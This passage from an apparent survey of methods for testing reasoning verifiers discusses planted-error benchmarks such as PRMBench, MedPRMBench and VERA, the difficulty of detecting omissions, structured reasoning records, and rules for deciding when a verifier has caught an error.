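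Some of the published examples in *PRMBench* are flawed. In one, the planted step begins "Incorrectly substitute", so a verifier could flag it without doing any algebra. In another, the intended error is the claim that x³ equals the cube root of x, but two steps later the chain also changes −2x to −x, an unrelated error that the accompanying explanation doesn't mention.

Two papers checked whether injected errors can be recognised by their style. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers, and human raters read 50 of the contradictions. They found that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, while only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. *Beyond Imitation* notes that a contradiction written by a person might disturb the flow just as much. In *EST-PRM* (2026), reviewers read 200 corrupted chains and found that 98% kept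 the style and formatting of the original.

Both checks relied on human readers, who might miss regularities that a verifier picks up. A stronger control is to have the model that wrote the errors also write correct rewordings, like the one of the pen chain.

Style can also hide an error. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a benchmark in which some items pair a deliberately short correct response with a detailed flawed one. A judge biased against short answers can prefer the flawed response even if it would have caught the error when comparing responses of similar length and detail.

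A tester who asks for subtler errors gets a harder test but less reliable labels. *RankJudge* (2026) plants flaws in conversations and ranks the resulting pairs by how hard they are for judges. The hardest pairs best separate strong judges, but a manual audit of 120 pairs found that the mislabelled and ambiguous ones were concentrated among the hardest. The published version leaves out the hardest 5%. This is a reasonable precaution, but it probably also removes some of the valid errors that the tester most wanted to keep.

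Experts know which mistakes are believable in their subject and which would matter. But they are slow, and two experts may plant different errors in the same chain, so it is hard to collect hundreds of comparable examples of one type. The usual compromise is for a model to draft the error and an expert to review it. In *FindTheFlaws*, experts changed five out of every six flawed drafts from GPT-4, which suggests that the review matters.

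In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physician review of planted errors improves medical training data. They trained one PRM on reviewed chains and another on the same material without the review. The PRM trained on reviewed data caught 76.7% of wrong steps, compared with 70.1% for the other, and raised at least one false alarm on 2.1% of correct chains, compared with 5.6%. These figures are about training data, but using the same unreviewed errors in test chains would presumably have made measurements of verifiers less accurate too.

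### PRMBench

*PRMBench* uses model-written errors on a large scale. The team took problems, answers and fully correct step-by-step solutions from PRM800K, and GPT-4o edited them using a separate prompt for each type of error. A filter removed outputs that lacked the required structure. Five volunteers with bachelor's degrees or the equivalent then checked 10% of the results. They judged over 92% of the edits to be plausible, wrong and of the intended type, and over 98% to be different from the original. If the first rate holds for the whole set, nearly 500 items could be faulty.

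The finished benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. A chain averages 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong. Eight of the nine categories contain planted errors and have between 750 and 758 problems each. The ninth has 165 problems with alternative correct solutions, which another model, QwQ, wrote and the team filtered.

The next table shows the share of wrong steps that verifiers caught in each category. The LLM judge column averages four commercial models: GPT-4o, o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0. The last column is for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the PRM with the highest overall score.

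| Group | Category | The edit | LLM judges | Best PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Non-redundancy | Adds an unnecessary step | 50.2% | 5.4% |
| Simplicity | Non-circular logic | Argues in a circle | 46.1% | 22.8% |
| Soundness | Empirical soundness | Contradicts an established fact or the problem | 62.5% | 50.6% |
| Soundness | Step consistency | Contradicts another step | 73.6% | 54.5% |
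| Soundness | Domain consistency | Uses a rule that doesn't apply here | 80.7% | 58.7% |
| Soundness | Confidence invariance | States something false with great confidence | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Sensitivity | Prerequisite sensitivity | Leaves out a necessary condition | 35.4% | 24.1% |
| Sensitivity | Deception resistance | Makes a subtle change that still looks right | 45.0% | 44.3% |
| Sensitivity | Multi-solution consistency | None: the solution is correct | – | – |

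The judges also wrongly flagged 12% to 21% of the correct steps, depending on the category, while the PRM wrongly flagged 3% to 10%. Some of the judges' advantage therefore comes from flagging steps more readily.

A redundant step is still correct, so a model trained to score correctness should accept it. This makes the PRM's 5.4% on redundancy less concerning. The LLM judges score each step separately for redundancy, which probably explains much of the gap between them and the PRM. Missing conditions are a more serious weakness. The judges' rate is lowest there, at less than half their rate for misapplied rules.

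In statistics, a test's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it detects, which for a verifier is the kill rate. *PRMBench* uses the word for a group of categories about attention to detail, and a high score in that group does not mean that the verifier catches a high share of errors. The group includes the 165 correct solutions, so a verifier can do well on that part by approving everything. Five of the seven open models that *PRMBench* prompted as judges scored 100 on it.

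The four commercial judges average 75.5 on "sensitivity", their best result of the three groups. Without the error-free category, that average falls to 63.6, almost the same as their 63.3 for simplicity. They caught the smallest shares of wrong steps in the two remaining categories.

The benchmark's main measure, PRMScore, combines performance on wrong and correct steps:

**PRMScore = ½ × F1 on wrong steps + ½ × F1 on correct steps**

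F1 on wrong steps depends on recall, the share of wrong steps that the verifier flags, and precision, the share of its flags that are right. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). GPT-4o flagged 58.2% of the wrong steps, but only about 39% of its flags were right, so its F1 on wrong steps was 46.7. Its F1 on correct steps was 86.9, and the average of the two is 66.8.

About 16% of steps are wrong, so a verifier that accepted every step would score about 46. The best models' scores are closer to that than to a perfect score. Gemini 2.0 Thinking and o1-mini both scored 68.8, though o1-mini was tested on only 394 of the problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2. Three human volunteers, who split a sample of 450 problems among themselves, scored 83.8.

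Some of the labels are open to dispute. In one example, the problem comes down to multiplying the squares of two sines, but at step 8 the planted passage starts using the formula for a *sum* of sines. The formula and the substitution into it are correct, but they don't help with a product. The benchmark labels step 8 as the first error. However, the first false statement is at step 12, where the sine of π/4 is treated as 1, so there is a good case for naming step 12 instead. The chain still reaches the right answer, 1/8, and then includes a comment that "the mistake" made no difference, which is another sign that the error was planted.

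*PRMBench* appeared at a computational linguistics conference in July 2025, and there is little sign of a full update since. In September 2025, its public leaderboard listed 16 models, none newer than Gemini 2.0, with a top score still at 68.8. It also gave Skywork-PRM-7B a score of 36.2, but the paper's main results give it 65.1. Elsewhere, the paper repeats the lower score and shows the model accepting only 30.1% of correct steps, compared with the 88.5% reported alongside the higher score. A change in the cut-off below which a step counts as wrong could easily produce this difference.

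*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) further trained Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, raising its score on the benchmark from 65.5 to 67.3. Scores rose from 55.0 to 63.2 for circular logic and from 57.7 to 61.9 for missing prerequisites, but fell from 78.5 to 75.0 for confident false statements. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4-nano and o4-mini, on samples of 200 problems from each of the three groups, so its results are not directly comparable with the full-benchmark scores.

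The base chains in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) come from PRM800K. Models trained on PRM800K may have already seen these chains, so the paper excludes those models from its comparison of PRMs.

### Errors that leave something out

Missing conditions were the hardest category for the commercial judges in *PRMBench*, and two studies outside mathematics also found omissions hard to spot. This may be because an omission leaves no false sentence to object to. The reader has to know what the argument needed and notice that it's missing.

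*Critical or Compliant?* tested whether people notice errors injected into reasoning chains. The researchers had GPT-4V write chains of reasoning about 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with an image and a short text, judging the behaviour acceptable or unacceptable. A language model and two annotators checked that these chains were free of errors. The researchers then used edit rules to introduce an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail into some of them. Two annotators found the intended error in 95.8% of the edited chains and an unintended one in 3.3%. Each of 800 online workers read a single chain and said whether it contained "a factual or logical error".

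People flagged 69.0% of the chains with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the clean chains. The rate for omissions was about 24 points higher than for clean chains, and the rates for the other two errors were each more than 50 points higher.

People were also less likely to flag an error when the chain used phrases such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", so a tester comparing operators should keep the tone the same across chains.

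The gap between omissions and other errors is large, but the design leaves some doubt about its cause. Each scenario appeared with only one type of error, so some of the difference could come from the scenarios. People didn't have to say where the error was, so some who flagged a faulty chain may have been objecting to something else. The wording of the question might also have discouraged them from reporting omissions, because a reader can notice a missing premise without considering it a factual or logical error. Wording mattered for the models, which caught far more omissions once the prompt listed the types of error.

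In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI reviewers on ten open-access psychology papers. With help from Claude, he drew up 62 categories of error, from faulty statistics to poor generalisation, and planted ten errors in each paper. Nine general-purpose models and two commercial review tools then reviewed the papers. A language model compared their comments with the list of planted errors.

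The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about whether the study was preregistered and that the paper reported every measure and exclusion. Without them, a reader cannot rule out that the researchers picked the results that suited them, but no system pointed this out.

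Litvak's result is only weak evidence that current models can't detect omissions, because of how he chose the errors. The errors in his first version were so basic that the models caught nearly all of them, so he made the test harder, partly by deleting text. He doesn't report how many of the 100 errors were omissions, so the seven can't be turned into a miss rate. Some may not be errors by a lenient standard, since many sound papers don't mention advance registration.

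Litvak also acknowledges that he only spot-checked the planted errors and the matching of comments to them, and that he didn't measure false alarms. The missing false-alarm rate matters because the systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and caught 71 errors. Many of its other comments may have been fair criticisms of the original papers, but nobody checked them.

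Litvak compares his result with AbsenceBench, an earlier test in which models see both the original and the edited document and have to identify what was removed. Models do badly even with the original to compare against, which suggests that the difficulty isn't only in knowing what a good paper or argument should contain.

*PRMBench* has some contrary evidence in its extension to physics, chemistry and biology, which has 5,504 problems with errors made in much the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored between 72.9 and 75.5 on missing prerequisites in these subjects, slightly above its overall score in each. On the original mathematics problems it scored 60.3, well below its overall 68.2. Whether omissions are the hardest errors to detect evidently depends on the subject and on how the tester makes them.

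### A medical test

*MedPRMBench* adapts the *PRMBench* categories to medicine. It keeps seven, redefines two and adds five: removing a safety check, inventing a piece of evidence, reversing the order of cause or time, altering a quantity, and considering too few possible diagnoses. In one example of invented evidence, the chain cites a result for AFP, a blood marker for certain tumours, that appears nowhere in the case. Several steps rely on this result, but the chain still reaches the correct diagnosis, so checking only the final answer would miss the error.

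The team started from seven collections of medical questions, some with reasoning written by experts and some with reasoning written by models. Three language models took turns to write the errors, and a program compared the texts to confirm which steps had changed. Then 86 physicians reviewed 14,982 candidates, and a second physician checked nearly all of the reviews. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with a correct and a faulty chain, and 113,910 step labels. When two physicians independently labelled the steps of 1,000 faulty chains, they agreed on 84.7% of them.

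Unusually, a physician's correction counted toward the final labels only if at least two of three models supported it, and the team dropped the 1,600 candidates that failed this vote. Some of those corrections may have been wrong. But if physicians were right about errors that the models couldn't detect, the vote would have removed the cases that current verifiers are most likely to miss.

Zheng and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter PRM on 6,870 similar questions. It raised a false alarm on only 2.0% of the correct chains in the test set, and its success on the faulty ones varied a great deal with the type of error:

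- altered quantity: 97.5% of wrong steps caught
- alternative solutions wrongly dismissed: 96.8%
- misleading detail inserted: 95.5%
- safety check removed: 68.8%
- medical fact replaced with a false one: 67.2%
- prerequisite step deleted: 53.4%

Deleted prerequisites are again the hardest errors to detect. But the PRM did slightly worse on false medical facts than on missing safety checks, even though a false fact leaves nothing out. A small model may not have learned these facts.

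By contrast, nine leading general-purpose models, prompted as judges without special training, had the most trouble with chains containing redundant steps or misleading details, where their PRMScores averaged 64.5 and 67.0. Chains with a deleted prerequisite averaged 71.4, slightly above the overall average of 70.4. But these scores cover every step of a chain, and a faulty chain has 3.3 wrong steps on average, often of several types, so a judge could miss the omission and still score well on the rest. The percentages for the trained PRM count only the steps that physicians marked with the error in question, so they are better evidence about omissions.

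The trained PRM caught 81.3% of wrong steps in chains based on expert-written reasoning and 69.1% in model-generated chains. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that it isn't just recognising corrupted machine text. But models wrote the errors in both sets, and a machine-written error may stand out more among sentences written by a doctor. Testing the PRM on correct steps rewritten by the same models would help to settle the question.

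Training on omissions helps the PRM catch them. When the team removed the training chains that contained deleted prerequisites, the PRM caught 7.4 percentage points fewer of those errors than when they removed the same number of comparable chains. For missing safety checks, the difference was 20.2 points. Keeping these examples also raised the share of correct chains with a false alarm, by 1.3 points for prerequisites and 1.6 points for safety checks. These are large increases for a model whose overall false-alarm rate is 2.0%.

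## Planting errors in reasoning written as structured records

A program can plant errors more precisely if the model writes its reasoning in labelled fields, each holding one kind of information, instead of in prose. But someone first has to define the fields, and not all reasoning fits into them.

The most developed example is VERA, which Hu and colleagues built to check models' explanations of security faults in C and C++ code. It consists of a record format and a verifier that reads the records.

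### A record in four blocks

A C program obtains a block of memory from the system, uses it and then frees it, after which the system may reuse it. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and dereferencing a pointer means accessing the memory at that address. A program that dereferences a pointer after freeing the memory it points to has a use-after-free fault, which an attacker may be able to exploit.

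The running example is a function that removes an entry from a cache. It looks up the entry and keeps its address in a pointer, `e`. It calls `cache_remove`, which takes the entry out of an index but doesn't free it. It then lowers a counter, `e->refs`, and frees the entry if the counter has reached zero. Finally, it writes `e->name` to a log, which is the use-after-free, because the name was in the memory the function just freed.

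A misleading comment in the code suggests that `cache_remove` gets rid of the entry itself. The model believed the comment, so it reported a use-after-free at `e->refs`, where there isn't one. Its verdict was right and its reason was wrong. Its record has four blocks:

- **Scope.** The model lists the pointer `e`, its starting state (allocated) and three operations: an allocation by `cache_lookup`, a free by `cache_remove` and a dereference at `e->refs`. It leaves out the real frees and the faulty read.
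- **Trace.** The model names the paths through the function, such as P1 if `e` is null and P2 if it isn't. It then lists each operation with its path and the resulting state of `e`. On P2, `e` changes from allocated to freed at `cache_remove`.
- **Properties.** The model states which weaknesses it has found, here a use-after-free.
- **Conclusion.** The model gives its verdict, "vulnerable", and the weakness that justifies it.

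The false belief about `cache_remove` now occupies a definite place in the record, where a program can compare it with the code.

### Eight failure types, each with its own check

Hu and colleagues define eight types of failure, each with its own planted edits and its own stage in the verifier. One type concerns aliases, which are two or more pointers to the same memory. Freeing the memory through one pointer affects all of them.

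| Failure type | Planted edits | What VERA checks | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope error | Add or remove a variable; add or remove an operation; give a wrong starting state | Whether the scope block matches the code | Rules |
| External assumption | Insert an unsupported claim into a written justification | Whether the code supports each claim | Language model |
| Fabricated path | Make a path's condition vague; refer to an undeclared path in the trace; refer to one in a path's condition | Whether the trace uses only declared paths | Rules |
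| Dead code | Move evidence into code that can never run | Whether the trace relies on code such as `if (0)` | Rules |
| Incomplete trace | Add or drop a step | Whether the trace omits operations listed in the scope block | Rules |
| Wrong state transition | Reverse the order of transitions or, for memory leaks, insert a false free | Whether each change of state is allowed and in the right order | Rules |
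| Alias error | Add or erase the steps that identify aliases | Whether the aliases are right and share one state | Language model |
| Inconsistent verdict | Flip the verdict; flip both the stated weakness and the verdict | Whether trace, properties and verdict agree | Mostly rules |

That makes 13 operators. The paper's own list has 14 entries because the undeclared path in the trace appears under two failure types.

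### What the verifier caught

For the main experiment, Hu and colleagues used records written by Claude Sonnet 5 about five kinds of weakness: use-after-free, null pointer dereference, double free, memory leak and unreleased resource. They sampled 20 records for each combination of weakness and dataset and applied every applicable operator, which produced 2,768 mutants. They preferred base records in which VERA itself had found no error, and otherwise used ones with only minor warnings.

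The experiment compared VERA with a judge that goes through the same eight stages but uses a language model for all of them. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral Large were each used in turn as the judge's model, and also for the VERA stages that need a language model. A mutant counted as caught only if the verifier flagged the stage that the operator targeted. A flag at any other stage counted as an off-target false positive.

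The table covers the six stages that VERA checks wholly or mostly by rules. Each cell gives the range of kill rates across the five weaknesses, with the range of off-target rates in brackets.

| Stage | VERA | GPT-4.1 alone | DeepSeek-V3 alone | Mistral Large alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | 0.53–0.68 (0.00) | 0.53–0.75 (0.03–0.15) | 0.69–0.79 (0.17–0.30) | 0.98–1.00 (0.00–0.02) |
| Path identity | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.68–0.75 (0.00–0.03) | 0.42–0.64 (0.06–0.16) | 0.99–1.00 (0.09–0.26) |
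| Dead code | 0.44–0.91 (0.00) | 0.20–0.35 (0.00) | 0.22–0.55 (0.01–0.05) | 1.00 (0.15–0.22) |
| Trace coverage | 0.59–0.71 (0.00) | 0.10–0.44 (0.02–0.11) | 0.63–0.79 (0.19–0.35) | 0.94–1.00 (0.00–0.01) |
| State transitions | 1.00 (0.01–0.05) | 0.00–0.50 (0.05–0.16) | 0.62–0.91 (0.12–0.38) | 1.00 (0.00–0.01) |
| Verdict consistency | 1.00 (0.00–0.02) | 0.86–1.00 (0.00) | 0.75–0.94 (0.04–0.10) | 0.89–1.00 (0.14–0.19) |

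VERA caught every planted error in path identity, state transitions and verdicts, with almost no off-target flags. For trace coverage, the paper's text gives a kill rate of 91.5%, but its results table gives 59% to 71%. The table is probably right, because the paper's discussion of limitations also describes recall at this stage as moderate. The check may miss errors because it looks for omitted operations and has no obvious way to detect a step that the operator has added.

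The two stages that rely on a language model did worse. VERA caught 20% to 47% of unsupported assumptions with GPT-4.1 and 41% to 55% with DeepSeek, but at least 90% with Mistral. It caught 17% to 33% of alias mutants with GPT-4.1, 17% to 83% with DeepSeek and 50% to 100% with Mistral. Rates like 17%, 33% and 83% suggest that there were very few alias mutants, perhaps six for some weaknesses, so the alias rates are unreliable.

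Hu and colleagues attribute Mistral's high kill rates to flagging too much. That fits path identity, dead code and verdicts, but not the other three stages in the table, where Mistral had almost no off-target flags. It clearly beat VERA's rules on scope and trace coverage. The scoring may have made Mistral look better than it was, because Hu and colleagues excluded errors already in the base record. If Mistral flagged these stages in nearly every record, edited or not, the exclusion could have hidden most of its false alarms. Its flag rates on the unedited records would show whether this happened, but the paper doesn't give them.

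### How much of the result is built in

The operators and the checks come from the same list of failure types and use the same fields. For example, one operator makes the trace refer to a path not declared in the record, and one check looks for undeclared paths. A perfect kill rate here shows that the check works as designed, but provides little evidence about how well it would catch mistakes that no rule covers.

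VERA's low off-target rates also partly result from how the base records were selected. Most of them had presumably already passed all of VERA's stages, and a rule that passed a record before an edit will usually pass it again if the edit affects something else. The language-model judge lacked this advantage because nobody selected the records for passing its checks.

Hu and colleagues acknowledge the first problem but answer that their operators match errors that models really make. To support this, they sampled 3,000 unedited records from six models and had the three judge models list any flaws, without giving them categories. The judges reported 41,365 errors under 324 labels. The team placed all but 21 of these errors in its eight types, and on that basis claims that the types cover over 99.95% of errors.

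No person checked whether the 41,365 reports were right, and the team itself decided which type each label belonged to. The judges also disagreed a great deal, with DeepSeek reporting 2,205 inconsistent verdicts and GPT-4.1 reporting 152 in the same records. Because the judges read structured records, they had little chance to report kinds of error that the format can't express.

Even if the coverage claim is true, the operators may not represent the errors within each type. About 91% of the path errors that the judges reported were vague conditions, and under 10% were references to undeclared paths. The path check, as the paper describes it, looks only for undeclared paths, so it should miss most of these errors despite its perfect score. One operator does make conditions vague, but the paper doesn't explain how the check could have caught those mutants.

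*Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) covers models that predict what a program will output. The team examined only traces that led to a wrong output, and marked the program statement at which the reasoning first went wrong. This gives the labels a firmer basis, because every trace in the sample contains a real failure, but it misses flawed reasoning that reaches the right output.

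### The 87% figure

The VERA paper's best-known result is that judges reading ordinary prose explanations miss 87% of the reasoning flaws that VERA detects. This figure measures disagreement with VERA's own flags, so if VERA flags a sound record and the prose judge finds nothing wrong, that counts as a miss. The judges and VERA also read different texts, because the model wrote one explanation in prose and another as a record, and may have made a mistake in only one of them.

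The paper's comparison of overall verdicts also implies a figure lower than 87%. With GPT-4.1 as the prose judge, both methods found an error in 32% of cases, and they disagreed in 61%. Even if VERA was the one that found an error in every disagreement, the prose judge missed 61 of every 93 cases VERA flagged, or about 66%. The same calculation gives at most 78% for DeepSeek and 59% for Mistral. The 87% may instead count flags at individual stages.

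Some of VERA's flags are clearly correct. In one record, the model set a pointer to null and dereferenced it in the next step, yet reported no null dereference. VERA flagged inconsistent verdicts in 50% to 69% of each model's records, but it is hard to know how many of these are real. GPT-4.1 caught at least 86% of the *planted* verdict errors when it checked stage by stage, so its 152 reports in 3,000 natural records are surprisingly few. The prompts differed, which may explain some of the gap. To explain the rest, many of VERA's flags must concern errors less obvious than a flipped verdict, or not be errors at all.

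Security experts could settle this by reviewing a sample of flags, but there is no existing set of answers to check the flags against. *Evaluating and Enhancing the Vulnerability Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that benchmarks in this field often lack structured expert labels.

Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Models to Test the Judge*, compared their results with human judgement. They planted errors in class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a software system and how they relate, and tested six judges (three models with two prompts each). Annotators also checked 428 criticisms that these judges had made of ten unedited diagrams. Of the 15 pairs of judges, 11 ranked in the same order by kill rate (the share of planted errors caught) as by the share of criticisms that were valid, and the correlation between the two measures was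 0.62. This is encouraging, but with only six judges a correlation of that size could easily arise by chance. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.3-codex caught almost the same share of planted errors (86.6% and 87.1%), but only 35.5% of GPT-5-mini's criticisms were valid, compared with 63.7% of GPT-5.3-codex's.

### What structured records make easier

The method is still useful despite these limits. Hu and colleagues got 2,768 exactly labelled mutants without hiring annotators, and anyone with the records and the operators could make more. VERA's rule-based checks also give the same result every time, so a developer can change one part of the system and see which stage improves.

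The results by stage also show where other verifiers are weak. GPT-4.1 on its own caught most flipped verdicts but at most 44% of errors in trace coverage. A developer using it as a judge wouldn't know from an overall kill rate to add a separate check for omitted steps.

An exact edit can still be harmless. Delcourt and colleagues point out that deleting a superfluous class from a poor diagram may improve it. They inspected 79 difficult mutants and found that 10 were borderline.

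The logs of AI agents already suit this method because they usually separate each step into the model's reasoning, its tool call and the tool's reply. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) plants single faults in the logs of agents that work with medical records, starting from runs that the team had verified as correct. For each fault, it notes whether the final answer changed. If the answer is the same, the tester knows in advance that a judge that sees only the task and the answer cannot detect the fault. Mohammadi's simulated customer-service agent followed a script, so a program could label all 400 logs exactly.

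### Which reasoning fits

VERA's format works because memory has only three states (null, allocated and freed) and a few operations that change them. To cover another weakness, someone has to define its states, operations and violations. Many subjects have no comparable short list of states, and it is hard to imagine one for a legal argument or for the choice of method in a proof.

Formal logic suits structured records well. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) have a model write an argument as a list of claims, each with the premises and earlier claims that support it. A second stage translates each step into logic, and a theorem prover checks it. Across three sets of problems, 93% of steps passed, but the rate was 85% on the set experts had written in more natural language. The prover rejected only about 3% of simple "if A then B; A; so B" steps, but 22% to 29% of steps that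 merged several inferences or restated a claim in other words. Some of the rejected steps may have been sound but badly translated. Canoğlu and Qara haven't tested arithmetic, reasoning about time, or rules that allow exceptions.

Records like these would help testers plant errors that consist of a missing condition. Deleting a condition from prose is risky because the argument may still be valid without it. With a record, a tester could delete one premise from a claim's list of support and have the prover confirm that the claim no longer follows. The reliability of that check would depend on how accurately the reasoning was translated into logic.

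Even school arithmetic can be hard to write as structured records. In *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025), GPT-5 wrote solutions as typed operations, and a program checked how the values and units fitted together. At least one solution passed for 140 of 199 questions under loose requirements, and for 112 under strict ones. The solutions that passed were more often right under the strict requirements (91.6% compared with 87.2%), but about two in five of the rejected solutions also had the right answer. A tester who used only the accepted solutions would therefore be measuring the verifier on the reasoning that is easiest to formalise. Type checks also miss many errors. For example, a rule against adding dollars to pens would still allow 96 + 15 in the pen chain, because both numbers count pens.

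The alternative is to let the model write ordinary prose and translate it afterwards. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step into logic and looks for premises that support it. Whole chains passed 45% of the time on rule puzzles, 25% on biomedical questions and 15% on tax law, although the final answers were right 76% to 81% of the time. Chains failed most often because a step lacked adequate support, and less often because a step couldn't be translated. If the translation is wrong, a tester who edits it may plant an error in a claim that the model never made.

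In *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs*, Sistla, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extracted formal claims from an agent's prose about program code. Their method confirmed the reasoning in 13 of 20 cases of uninitialised variables and caught 6 of 8 wrong judgements about whether two programs were equivalent. These errors occurred naturally, so the result doesn't depend on planted errors resembling real ones. But the user has to supply the condition a correct answer must meet, and open-ended questions may have no obvious one.

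### What the format changes

Making a model fill in fields can change how well it reasons. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% whether or not it had to answer in JSON, while the smaller Claude Haiku scored 36 percentage points lower with JSON. *The Format Tax* (2026) found losses in most open-weight models but little or none in recent closed ones.

Researchers disagree about why structured output lowers accuracy. *The Format Tax* attributes most of the loss to the request for structure in the prompt. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the request changed accuracy only slightly, while software that forced the output to be valid JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 25.3 points, depending on the model. The two papers tested different models, so both findings could be right.

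Structured reasoning can also improve accuracy. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) found that when models had to state premises, trace the paths through the code and derive a conclusion, their accuracy at judging whether two code changes were equivalent rose from 78% to 88%.

A model's records may contain different mistakes from its prose, so a verifier's kill rate on one may not carry over to the other. *The Format Tax* reports that letting a model reason first and format afterwards recovers most of the accuracy lost to formatting. The drawback for a tester is that the record then becomes a summary of earlier reasoning, and the model may correct or omit a mistake while writing it.

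A sparse record also gives the verifier less to check. Hu and colleagues warn that a model that writes little may appear to reason better than it does. In their study, five of six models produced usable records at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano failed to do so about a quarter of the time, and the researchers left those failures out of the analysis.

Human reviewers may not benefit from added structure either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people reasoning in six formats, some of it containing a planted error. All six formats were prose, much looser than VERA's fields. People preferred the formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding errors in plain step-by-step reasoning, and they more often mistook correct reasoning for wrong in the formats they preferred.

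## Deciding whether the verifier caught the error

The tester runs the verifier on the mutants and decides which replies count as catches. The tester can count any objection to the chain, require the verifier to name the right step, or require it to say what is wrong with that step. A process reward model (PRM) outputs only scores, so the tester has to decide how low a score, or how large a drop, counts as an objection. The same replies can produce very different kill rates depending on which rule the tester chooses.

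### Four replies to one mutant

In one mutant of the pen chain, step 2 reads 96 + 15 = 111 and step 3 carries the mistake forward to 222 dollars. The table shows scores for four replies a verifier might give.

| Reply | Any objection | Right step | Right fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This solution is wrong." | Yes | No | No |
| "Step 3 is wrong, because the shop takes 162 dollars." | Yes | No | No |
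| "Step 2 is wrong, because 96 + 15 is 112." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Step 2 adds the faulty pens instead of removing them." | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a verifier gave each kind of reply to a quarter of the mutants, its kill rate would be 100%, 50% or 25%, depending on the rule. The third reply scores higher than the second but is arguably worse. In the second, the verifier works out the right answer but blames the wrong step. In the third, it objects to correct arithmetic and lands on the planted error by luck.

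In *MR-GSM8K*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied all three rules to the same replies. The wrong solutions to school mathematics problems contained natural errors, which annotators had located and explained. GPT-4-Turbo rejected 91.8% of the wrong solutions, named the first wrong step in 48.8%, and also gave the right reason in 46.3%. Phi-3, a much smaller model, rejected 98.5%, named the step in 32.9%, and also gave the reason in 18.0%, so it ranks above GPT-4-Turbo only under the first rule. Phi-3 accepted only 11.3% of the correct solutions, compared with 69.5% for GPT-4-Turbo, so many of its rejections probably had little to do with the errors. Both models are long out of date, but a newer verifier could show the same pattern.

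Software testers face a similar choice, because a mutant can crash before any test compares its output with the expected one. Du, Palepu and Jones, in *To Kill a Mutant* (2023), found that crashes contribute substantially to kills. In *Understanding and Characterizing Mock Assertions in Unit Tests* (2025), 2,515 of 4,976 killed mutants (51%) would have been killed even if the tests had checked nothing. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) proposes a stricter score that gives credit only when a test's own check detects the change.

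The right rule for counting an error as caught depends on what the verifier is for. If a system only uses the verifier to discard bad chains, nobody reads its reasons, so it is fair to count any objection as a catch, as long as the tester also reports false alarms. If a person or a model will use the reply to repair the chain, the verifier needs to identify the step that contains the error and preferably what is wrong with it.

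### Naming the step

Localisation is easy to score if the verifier answers with a number. In *LSR-Ben* (2026), which tests PRMs on logic and science problems, the correct answer is the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. A program can compare the verifier's answer with the correct one, and a tester can report detection and localisation separately, as Mittal and Arike do.

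Exact comparison is difficult when the injected error is a missing step. If the tester deletes step 2 of the pen chain, a verifier could reasonably flag the step before the gap, the step after it or the gap itself. Mohammadi had this problem with customer-service records in which the agent stops too early. He labelled the agent's last step as the faulty one, so a judge that gives the missing next action scores a miss. On the other five types of fault, the 14-billion-parameter judge identified the right step for all 209 faults it detected. On the early stops, it gave a step outside the record 34 times, and all 34 counted as misses.

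This convention affects the ranking of the judges. Across all 300 faults, the 14-billion-parameter judge detected the fault and named the right step in 72.3% of cases. The 8-billion-parameter judge, which had flagged every clean record, scored 74.0%. A judge that flags everything almost never misses a location by failing to flag the record. If the 34 answers had counted as correct, the larger judge would have scored about 84%, though the smaller one might also have gained from a looser rule.

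The smaller judge's verdicts were useless for telling faulty records from clean ones, but it named the right step in 222 of the 297 faulty records it flagged. Its answers could have helped someone who already knew a record was faulty to find the error.

### Naming the fault

The tester can also ask the verifier to choose the type of error from a list. Mohammadi's larger judge detected 257 faults but gave the wrong type for 74 of them, though some of these answers are defensible. In one type of fault, the agent looks up the refund policy for a product code that doesn't exist. The judge detected all 50 of these but classified 35 as use of the wrong tool, which is a reasonable description of a pointless look-up. The score therefore partly measures whether the judge separates the categories the same way the tester does.

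A verifier that describes the fault in its own words doesn't have to fit it into a category. But the tester then has to decide whether the description refers to the planted error, and usually has to automate that decision when there are thousands of mutants.

### Matching complaints to planted errors

The simplest automatic method is to have the verifier fill in structured fields, such as a step number and an error type, and then to compare those fields with the label. Hu and colleagues similarly count a catch only if the verifier flags the stage that the edit targeted. This comparison gives the same result every time, but a verifier can still flag the right stage for the wrong reason.

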